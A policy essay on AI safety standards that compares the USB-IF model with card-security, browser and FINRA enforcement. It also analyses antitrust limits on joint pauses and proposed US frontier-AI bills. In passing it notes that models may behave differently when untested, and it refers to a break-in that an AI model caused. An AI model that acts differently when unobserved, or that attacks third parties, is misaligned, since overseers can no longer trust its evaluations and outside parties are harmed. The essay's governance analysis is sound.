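| Hire an outside auditor by a given date | Yes |
| Release the same model that was tested | Yes for the model's file, less easily for its tools and safeguards |
| Refuse nearly all of a secret set of dangerous requests | Mostly, until the questions leak |
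| Hold back any model that can break into a given network | Yes if a run succeeds; failures prove much less |
| Hold back any model that speeds up AI research beyond a set amount | Not reliably |
| Behave the same way when nobody is testing | No |

The requirements at the top are test-method and process standards, and assessors could check them roughly as well as a USB laboratory checks a cable. Those at the bottom are mostly what a limit standard would need. Cotra goes further and argues that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify. She would rather have outside investigators produce much more evidence before standards are written, so that the standards have a solid basis.

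That could take longer than the developers have. A partial answer is to set the limit well below the point of danger, as engineers do when they rate a bridge for less weight than it can bear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. With a wide enough margin, a disagreement about the measurement need not be disastrous. But a wide margin means that developers will sometimes have to delay a model that would have been harmless, and they will be under the most pressure to argue about the measurement when that happens.

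## Would competition law allow rival developers to set a safety standard?

Suppose the leading AI developers agreed on a test with a wide safety margin and promised each other to withhold any model that failed. A US court might well treat that promise as an illegal agreement between competitors to limit what they sell, even if it had no objection to the test. Competition law, or antitrust law in the US, is fairly lenient when rivals agree on how to measure a product but much stricter when they agree to supply less of it, and good motives are not much of a defence.

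### Why rivals may agree on a plug

The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, whatever the firms' reasons. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

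An agreement on a connector removes some competition, because buyers no longer choose between plugs. But it also lets any company's mouse work with any company's computer, so mouse makers have to compete on price and quality. The USB contracts also leave Adopters free to make other connectors and let competitors get the licence. A court applying the rule of reason would find little harm to weigh against the benefits.

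The meetings carry more antitrust risk than the connector, because engineers who meet to discuss voltages could end up discussing prices. USB-IF's board has therefore adopted antitrust guidelines for everyone who takes part in its activities. Such rules are common among technology consortia. The MIDI Association's *Antitrust Guidelines*, written for the companies behind a standard for electronic musical instruments, ban any talk of prices, profit levels, customers, territories or dividing up markets, even at informal gatherings. The HDMI Forum's *Antitrust Compliance Guidelines* (2020), for a video connector, commit the group to following the competition laws of the US, the EU, Korea and Japan. The USB guidelines are presumably similar.

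AI developers could easily write a test method under rules like these. They would need to discuss how many attempts a model gets and which tools it may use, but not what they charge or when they plan to launch. If they met to discuss delaying a release, however, they would have to discuss launch dates.

### What the standards statute protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint projects extra antitrust protection, and Congress extended it to standards organisations in 2004. Courts must judge a qualifying organisation's standards work under the rule of reason. Someone who wins an antitrust suit normally collects three times their loss, but an organisation that has notified the government owes only the loss itself.

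The USB Implementers Forum filed its notification in November 2005, according to the Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2005). Suppose a court later found that the forum and its members had illegally shut out a manufacturer, costing it $100 million. If the protection applied, the forum would owe $100 million. Its members could still owe three times that, $300 million, because the statute's definition of a standards organisation excludes participating companies. The forum's revenue is only about $5 million a year, so the manufacturer would mostly seek payment from the members anyway.

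It's also doubtful whether a consortium run by its founders qualifies. The statute requires the five attributes of a voluntary consensus standard, including balance and a route of appeal. Filing a notification doesn't prove that an organisation has them, and in the anti-virus testing case the Justice Department treated whether the organisation had them as a question of fact. The USB notice covers product tests, logos and supplementary specifications. According to the notice, the forum's purposes "do not include amending or developing" the core specifications, which the Promoters develop. Seven companies that hold all the votes would have trouble showing balance, and so would three AI companies that kept control of SAFA.

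The founders could instead seek protection as a joint venture, which would cover the companies themselves. Felstead argues that designing tests together and exchanging technical benchmarks would probably qualify. But the statute excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, so a joint venture to delay model releases probably would not qualify.

A consortium that fits neither category can still be legal, but it has to rely on ordinary competition law, under which courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards.

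### Two safety codes that ended in court

Competitors have abused safety standards before, and two of those cases reached the US Supreme Court.

Hydrolevel, a small company, made devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 it won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote the safety code for boilers, and a McDonnell & Miller vice-president was vice-chairman of the subcommittee responsible. He and the chairman helped prepare a letter asking the society whether a cut-off with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code. The society's staff passed the letter to the same chairman, who drafted a reply implying that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business.

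In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for a scheme its volunteers had carried out with its apparent authority, even though the society hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, a private code that many state and local governments wrote into law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. The association that wrote the code was due to vote on a proposal to approve plastic conduit at its 1980 annual meeting. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their memberships and attendance. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

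The Court rejected the steel companies' defense that they had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally allows. It held that a company with an economic interest could not claim this immunity when it helped decide a private standard that itself restrained trade.

Neither ruling established that the excluded product was safe. The steel makers had raised a real question about whether burning plastic would give off toxic fumes, but they paid to win the vote. The Court said that private standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedures keep out biased members. The cases are a reason for SAFA not to let an engineer from Google or OpenAI decide whether a rival's model has passed.

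### Tests, audits and the information they reveal

Felstead identifies four antitrust concerns about joint safety work.

| Concern | How it could arise among AI developers |
|---|---|
| Output restriction | They agree to delay models or limit what the models can do |
| Price fixing | They agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, to keep safety research funded |
| Market allocation | One takes business customers and another takes consumers, to avoid duplicating work |
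| Sharing sensitive information | Safety data reveals launch dates or product plans |

A test-method standard mainly raises the last of these. OpenAI and Anthropic largely avoided it in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Testing unreleased models together would be more useful but riskier, because each company would learn what its rival was about to sell. An outside assessor could run the tests and pass on only the safety results. Felstead thinks most joint testing and incident sharing would probably survive a legal challenge, but that companies may avoid it anyway because they are unsure whether it is legal.

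Process standards are mostly lawful too. Competitors can agree that each will hire an outside auditor and report its serious incidents, as long as the reports leave out commercial plans. They shouldn't agree on what to pay the auditors, because that could count as price fixing.

SAFA's plan to certify auditors creates another risk, because a rejected auditor might sue SAFA's members for a group boycott if they refused to hire anyone without a certificate. NSS, the testing firm that sued the anti-virus standards group, made a similar complaint about security companies that would not deal with testers who did not follow the group's standard. Such a claim would be harder to win if SAFA published its criteria and let rejected auditors appeal to somebody independent.

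### Why a promise to pause is different

A standard that limits AI development is much harder to defend under competition law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause could be the industry's most valuable safety measure and is also the one most likely to break antitrust law.

He bases his analysis on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. An evaluator tests each model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate the danger, add safeguards and resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which carry very different legal risks.

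| Version | What binds the developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Only public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between them | High, perhaps illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | Somewhere in between |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

A voluntary pause is low-risk because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. If several companies each decide to pause after reading the same alarming report, they haven't necessarily agreed to anything. But the features that would keep companies to a pause, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

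Under the promises that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, each company sets its own risk thresholds, so its promise looks like an independent business decision. If SAFA replaced those thresholds with a common one, and the members promised one another to stay below it, the standard would be stronger but the legal risk would be much greater.

Using a mutual auditor might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. Felstead compares this version with sports leagues, whose teams have to agree on rules before they can play. The comparison seems weak, because companies already sell AI models without agreeing on when to stop. The leading case on leagues isn't very encouraging either, because in 1984 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football and still struck them down.

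A court might also refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and the engineers could not argue otherwise in their defense.

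AI developers could answer that the engineers' customers were buying the buildings, while a dangerous model might harm millions of people who never bought anything. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient for this reason. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and separate suits by state governments.

White House encouragement wouldn't settle whether a shared standard is legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that officials had known of it or tacitly approved. The four steps of the September accord don't need much legal protection because they are process standards, but a limit agreed in the same talks would need it.

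### Has Washington offered an exemption?

Felstead suggests several ways to reduce the risk. Congress could amend the research statute to permit safety pauses that companies agree on through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. It could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could instead publish guidance.

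The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission had guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines presumed that some projects were lawful, such as those whose members held no more than 20% of the market, but this would have done little to help the leading AI developers. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

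Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department would sue over a particular plan. The letter gives only the department's present intention, and private companies and state governments can still sue.

Congress has considered an antitrust exemption for AI developers that share information about threats, but this would not cover an agreement to delay models. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill to create such an exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at an earlier stage. No exemption appears to have become law by early December.

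AI companies have asked for much more than the freedom to set a safety standard. They approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, though Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse".

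Their suspicion is understandable, because an exemption could spare the leaders from competing with one another while new rules burdened everybody else. But if Felstead is right about the law, a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would also have to ask for an exemption, so the request alone is weak evidence of motive.

Antitrust specialists seem to prefer guidance to an exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of experts in November. Most opposed an exemption, but many thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that antitrust agencies should not trade competition off against other social benefits and have no expertise in doing so. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust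 Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Guidance would probably be enough for test methods and most processes, where the main problem is uncertainty. It would be a poor basis for a limit standard because it doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs. A law requiring the pause would be much safer. Felstead also mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. Since the president is already brokering safety promises, this might be quicker than passing a new statute, though it would leave a lot of power with the White House.

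### Could the leaders use a standard to keep rivals out?

A standard can exclude competitors even if it doesn't name them. Suppose SAFA required an annual audit costing $5 million. A developer with annual sales of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on the audit, while one with sales of $50 million would spend 10%. If the leaders also decided which models needed an audit, they could set the threshold just low enough to cover a growing rival's models.

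A rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would exclude open-weight developers entirely, because they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Such a rule might be justified, just as the steel makers' worry about toxic fumes might have been. A court would ask how the standards body reached its decision, who voted, and whether a less restrictive rule would have worked.

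How much a standard excludes developers also depends on who uses it. A developer can ignore a voluntary test that no customer cares about. If the big cloud companies agreed to refuse every model without a certificate, the standard would be far more effective, but an excluded developer would also have a much stronger competition case against them.

Supporters of a shared standard can reply that free access to the text, open membership and a right of appeal would prevent most abuse. Free access helps least, because a small developer's main expense is the audit. Open membership helps only if somebody prevents one side from buying the vote the way the steel makers did. An appeal could have helped Hydrolevel if the people hearing it had no stake in the result.

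An AI safety body would need to give outsiders more say than the USB Implementers Forum does. It could limit each interest group's share of the votes and bar competitors from decisions about one another's models. It could also scale audit fees to revenue. At 0.05% of revenue, the small developer would pay $25,000, and the larger members would have to cover most of the rest.

### How European law differs

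The EU's main rule on agreements between companies, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, expressly covers those that limit production or technical development, so a joint pause would be an obvious target. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains. In theory, this gives a safety agreement a clearer route than US law does. But many of the people a pause protects would not be customers, and under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, wider social benefits count mainly where the people who benefit are largely the same as the buyers.

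The same guidelines are more permissive about ordinary standards, which are normally lawful if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and access is on fair terms. USB's closed group of Promoters doesn't fit the condition on participation very well, though its free licence easily meets the one on access.

The Commission has also punished rivals for cooperating to do less for safety and health. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers discussed this at regular technical meetings, some of which dealt with legitimate questions, such as the size of a filler neck. AI developers could misuse a safety standard in the same way, by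 agreeing on a weak common minimum and promising not to exceed it.

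## Which parts of the USB-IF model could a safety standard use, and what would have to enforce it?

Most parts of the USB-IF would be useful to an AI safety body, particularly for test methods, but none would make an unwilling developer hold back a finished model. USB never needed a way to force compliance, because a mouse that doesn't meet the specification doesn't work. The payment card, web security and stockbroking industries did need one, and each found somebody who could exclude rule-breakers.

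### The USB-IF, part by part

| Part of the USB-IF | Would it work for AI safety? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Founder control | Only for drafting test methods | Outsiders need votes, and rivals shouldn't judge each other's models |
| Open text | Yes | Dangerous test questions have to stay secret |
| Reciprocal patent licence | It would protect members but threaten nobody | Very little |
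| Paid membership | Yes, to fund shared tools | Fees have to rise with revenue |
| Laboratory testing | Yes | The developer shouldn't choose its own tester |
| Certified mark | Mainly for buyers such as banks and hospitals | The mark needs a model version and an expiry date |
| Unique IDs | Yes | Somebody has to check them |

Founder control made the USB specification quick to write. Speed would also help AI developers, whose tests go out of date within months, and three companies could probably agree on a format for reporting test results faster than thirty could. But founder control is dangerous when the founders choose a safety threshold. Each founder knows roughly which of its own models would cross the threshold, so it has a reason to favor a weak one, whereas Intel had no comparable reason to want a bad USB plug.

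The USB-IF's flat dues of US$5,000 would cover little of an AI safety body's budget. Suppose the body employs 100 evaluators at $500,000 each, since developers want to hire the same people, and spends another $50 million on computing. It would need 20,000 members at the USB-IF's rate to cover that $100 million. Six large developers could pay about $17 million each instead, but any of them could then do serious damage by leaving, because the body would lose a sixth of its budget, while the USB-IF loses about a thousandth of its dues when a member leaves.

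A USB manufacturer can fairly safely pick its own laboratory because another would get the same reading. An AI evaluator has much more discretion over how hard to try, so a developer would have good reason to pick a lenient one. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this with bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds, which damaged public trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. Somebody else should choose the evaluator, even if the developer pays.

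A certification mark would be less useful to the public than the USB logo, because most people never see packaging for an AI model. It could still help a hospital's purchasing department. No evaluator can show that a model is simply "safe", so the mark would have to mean that a particular version passed a particular test on a particular date. It should lapse when the developer changes the safeguards.

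Unique IDs may be the most underrated part of the USB-IF model. A webcam maker can skip the USB-IF's tests but can hardly do without a vendor ID, because the computer reads it from the device. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registers for frontier models and for autonomous agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf). If agents had to carry an ID, a bank's website could block any agent without one. A developer might copy another company's ID, as Palm did with Apple's, so an agent's ID would need a cryptographic signature. The ID would show who was responsible for the agent, but not whether the agent was safe.

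### Does a free patent licence have any force?

A company that makes USB docks without signing the adopters agreement risks a patent lawsuit, but AI developers who ignored a safety standard wouldn't face a similar risk.

Suppose the members of a standards body own patents on a way of testing whether a model can hack into networks, and they license it for free to any developer that follows the standard. A developer that doesn't want to run the test would lose only the right to use a method it didn't plan to use. The threat of losing the license is even weaker for a limit standard, because releasing a forbidden model early doesn't infringe the patents.

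Few patents seem to block the use of safety methods. Evaluators publish many of their techniques, and a 2014 US Supreme Court ruling made it harder to patent an abstract idea merely by running it on a computer. A company might well own a patent on a particular safeguard, such as a filter that catches questions about pathogens, but its rivals could probably build a different filter.

More ambitiously, the members could pool their patents on making models *stronger* and license them only to developers that comply. Developers that refused would at least risk losing something they want. Google, for example, holds a US patent on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. But its rivals have used that design for years, and Google doesn't appear to have sued them over it. A lawsuit would also be far too slow, since a frontier model may be out of date in five months and Lotes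 and Hon Hai argued over a connector for five years. The rivals would probably sue back, because they have patents of their own. And a patent pool wouldn't include much of what makes one developer's model better than another's, because it is kept secret rather than patented.

A standards body should not withhold help such as its shared testing tools or its warnings about new ways around safeguards. Refusing a licence to the maker of a bad dock may keep the dock out of the shops, but a careless AI developer's model would stay on the market without the warning and be easier to abuse.

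The free licence is still worth copying for two more modest reasons. It stops a member from getting its own patented method into a required test and then charging everyone else for it. Free text and software also make a standard easier to adopt. A small developer that can download a working test might run it within a week instead of spending months building one, and others could then compare its results with those of other developers. Intel planned to give away the logic design for a basic USB peripheral for much the same reason.

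### How card brands punish a careless shop

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB are competitors, but in 2006 they founded the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council to maintain one set of rules for protecting card numbers, so that shops wouldn't face a different security programme from each brand. The council writes the standard and qualifies outside assessors, which is close to what SAFA plans to do.

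The council leaves enforcement to the card brands and the banks that handle card payments. Each brand makes those banks responsible for the shops they serve, and the banks write the security standard into their contracts with those shops. A shop that doesn't take cards can ignore the standard, but one that does can face penalties for ignoring it and may eventually lose the ability to take cards, which few shops could survive.

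Heartland Payment Systems, a large American payment processor, had passed its security assessments when hackers stole data on roughly 130 million cards in 2008. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in March 2009 and put it back about two months later. Heartland also agreed to pay Visa's card issuers up to $60 million.

The contracts had force, but they mostly took effect after the theft. That is tolerable for card fraud, because banks can refund the money, but much less so if a model has helped someone release a pathogen. The card brands also want the rules to work, since fraud makes people nervous about using cards. An AI enforcer would need a similar reason to want its rules to work.

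### How browsers remove a certificate issuer

When a customer visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser has a list of the authorities it accepts. The authorities and the browser makers agree on minimum rules in the CA/Browser Forum. The forum can't remove an authority from a browser's list, because each browser maker decides that for itself.

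In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established certificate authority, in November. Entrust had repeatedly issued certificates that broke the rules, had been slow to revoke them and had not kept its promises to improve. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, followed Google. By the end of January 2025, Entrust had sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

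Google let the older certificates work until they expired, so Entrust's customers had time to find another supplier. The enforcer of an AI safety standard could treat a developer with a poor record the same way, refusing its next model but leaving the current one in service. This wouldn't be enough if the current model were already dangerous.

A company that can refuse a product has a large say in the product's standard, whatever the voting rules are. Browser makers can also impose a rule that the forum has rejected. In 2019 the certificate authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum certificate life from 825 days to 398, although the browser makers supported it. The next year Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days. The authorities had to comply because no bank would buy a certificate that failed on every iPhone.

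### How FINRA's compulsory membership works

FINRA makes and enforces rules for American brokers, licenses securities professionals and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It has leverage because a federal statute bars brokerages, with narrow exceptions, from dealing with the American public unless they belong to FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals from the people it punishes. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it, and expulsion normally ends the firm's business.

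A federal appeals court recently narrowed that last power. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), it stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably doesn't let a private body make such a decision on its own. An AI body with the same structure would presumably need a government official to confirm, quickly, any order to shut a developer out.

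FINRA's record is also mixed, as *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that the fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but didn't apply the label to any in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 firms that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it isn't a neutral critic, but it's very likely that at least one firm deserved the label.

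### Who could refuse an AI model?

| Body | Who enforces its rules | What a violator can lose | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card security council | Card brands, through banks' contracts | The ability to take cards | Cloud companies and large customers demand an audit in their contracts |
| CA/Browser Forum | Each browser maker | Acceptance by the browser | Cloud companies and app stores refuse an uncertified model |
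| FINRA | FINRA, under the SEC | The right to do business | A law forbids release by anyone outside the body |

Cloud companies look like the best private enforcers. Many developers rent computers from them to train models and serve customers, so a condition in the rental contract could apply long before a model is released. But Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have also invested heavily in developers that rent from them.

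Google, which makes Chrome and also issues certificates, has a similar double role on the web. Its incentives are better, though, because a bad certificate authority endangers Chrome's own users, while a cloud company may never deal with the people a dangerous model harms. Each cloud company would also have to decide separately, as browser makers do, because a joint refusal would risk a competition lawsuit.

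Open models are a bigger gap in enforcement. Almost everybody reaches websites through one of a few browsers, but anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded model without a cloud company's permission. App stores can't do much about this either.

Contracts would therefore support a process standard fairly well. A cloud company can check whether a customer has hired an auditor and loses little by requiring one. But to enforce a limit, it would have to turn away one of its biggest customers just as that customer's new model was about to bring in the most money. Of the three kinds of leverage, only FINRA's seems strong enough to enforce limits.

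### Hassabis's proposal and the Treasury-backed plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed making testing compulsory in two steps. At first, developers would voluntarily share their models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. The body's board would include independent experts and members of the open-source community. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret tests of its own. The same rules would apply to foreign and open models, but models below the frontier would be exempt.

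The proposal even contains a possible limit standard, since the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if things became serious enough. Hassabis doesn't explain who would decide when to slow down, or what would oblige a developer to comply. The main review would also come shortly before release, too late for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, according to Kahn. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. The leading laboratories were already close to agreement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside testing before release, and a body that could certify compliance and limit access to systems it considered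 too dangerous.

The Trump administration was considering a similar arrangement, in which an independent AI regulator would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The plan left open which tests the regulator would run, who would pay and what exactly the SEC would do.

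Under the plan, the SEC would supervise tests for biological weapons because, Kahn explains, it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and oversee it. Congress gave the SEC that authority for securities markets, so using it for AI would probably require a new law. The plan stalled before anyone had to settle whether it would.

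The plan appealed to developers partly because it would be more predictable than what they already faced. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to its latest Sol model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. So the US government can already hold up a frontier model by using powers that Congress didn't design for the purpose, but it has no published standard that developers could use to predict when it will do so. That gives developers a good selfish reason to want one, much as the threat of regulation seems to have helped self-regulation in other industries.

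### Who should write the rules, and who should pay?

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, accept a body like FINRA but would split its work into three parts. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing safety specifications. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations, with a defence research group such as RAND working alongside an organisation with civil rights expertise. Nguyen told the Lawfare podcast that evaluation needs more voices from outside both the AI labs and the government.

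FINRA tries to limit industry influence by giving public members a majority on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the public members' own interests can change over time. Their separation of funding is a cleaner solution, but they don't name the neutral funder. A foundation whose wealth came from AI shares would hardly be neutral, and Congress can cut an agency's budget when it dislikes the results.

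They also want each developer to promise money and model access together, for several years at a time, so that it can't quietly withdraw either one. This seems the most useful of their suggestions, because an evaluator with a large budget but no access to internal models can only study the models the company chooses to sell.

Other critics reject putting industry in charge at all. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the trade publication CIO that "self-regulation is not viable". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was more sympathetic to starting with voluntary tests, but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders, asking that the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. In the letter, published by the advocacy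 group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to pass stricter laws.

These positions are closer on test methods than they sound. ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* would have the regulator set the standards, drawing on industry practice. A consortium could still do much of the technical drafting. The plan would cover only a handful of well-funded developers and would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The positions differ mainly on who makes the final decision, which matters far more for a limit on models than for the layout of a test report.

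### The December 2026 bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Notable powers | Status in early December |
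|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards; the Commerce Secretary could block a release | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before every frontier release | Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a July bill |

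The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before release. A company would be liable for unintended actions that its models took against third parties, which would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The regulator could also make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". This is a strict limit standard in law. Hashim and colleagues say it would let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

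Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, said that "no industry gets to police itself" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That is an exaggeration, since several industries police themselves at least in part, including brokers and nuclear operators. But her conclusion still holds, because a federal agency oversees both brokers and nuclear operators.

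The FRONTIER Act is the easiest to combine with an industry consortium, because it would leave the most room for private standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft it came from, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Obernolte, a Republican, isn't formally a sponsor of Trahan's revision.

Schiff's announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, came in the last weeks of the 119th Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) belongs to the same Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Developers are also lobbying for weaker rules. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft Anthropic circulated in October could make it legally harder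 to stop a dangerous release.

### A design with three bodies

The three kinds of safety standard need different amounts of force, so it makes sense to give them to different bodies.

An open consortium, much like the USB-IF, would write test methods and the forms for reporting results and incidents. It would publish them for free under a reciprocal patent licence and keep the register of model IDs. Developers would pay for the shared tools and supply many of the engineers. Outsiders would hold at least half the votes, because even a test method can hide a danger, for instance by ending each hacking attempt too early. Auditors should therefore be free to go beyond the standard method, as long as they also report the standard result.

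A separate audit body would collect a levy from each frontier developer in proportion to its revenue. Each developer would commit, for five years at a time, to paying the levy and giving access to its models, including those that only its own staff use. The audit body would choose the evaluator, which would send a full report to the regulator and publish a version with every redaction marked. The audit body wouldn't decide whether to release a model, so its evaluators could report an unfavorable result without being responsible for a company's lost sales.

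A law would set the limits, and only the regulator could order a developer to wait. Until Congress passes one, contracts are the best substitute. Federal agencies could refuse to buy from a developer that hadn't been audited, and each cloud company could put the same condition in its rental terms. This might be enough to get audits started, but it probably wouldn't make a developer hold back a valuable model.

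Suppose a developer finishes training a model and wants its own engineers to start using it. The developer registers the model, and the audit body sends an evaluator. Without safeguards, the model breaks into a test network in 3 of 12 runs. The law in this example requires strong safeguards on any model that can do this, so the regulator tells the developer to wait until it has added them. Six weeks later, the evaluator makes 50 attempts to get past the new safeguards, and all fail.

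The regulator now has to make a decision, and 50 failures are weaker evidence than they look. If 5.8% of attempts succeeded, an evaluator would still see 50 failures in a row about one time in 20. To be equally confident that the success rate was below 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 failures in a row. Even those would be little evidence about tricks the evaluator hadn't thought of. Meanwhile, the developer is losing sales every day, and a rival has just released a similar model.

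### Where the design is weakest

The weakest point is the regulator's decision to stop a model. Even if the consortium supplies a good method and the auditor writes an honest report, the regulator still has to act quickly, on uncertain evidence, against a powerful company.

Nobody has clear legal authority to make that decision for safety reasons, and the agency most likely to get it is struggling. In July 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, lost a director who had been in the job for about three months, according to Kahn. The administration had already replaced its first choice because he once worked for Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, in a framework that relies on CAISI, a requirement to test models before release binds developers only as far as the agency can keep up with the releases.

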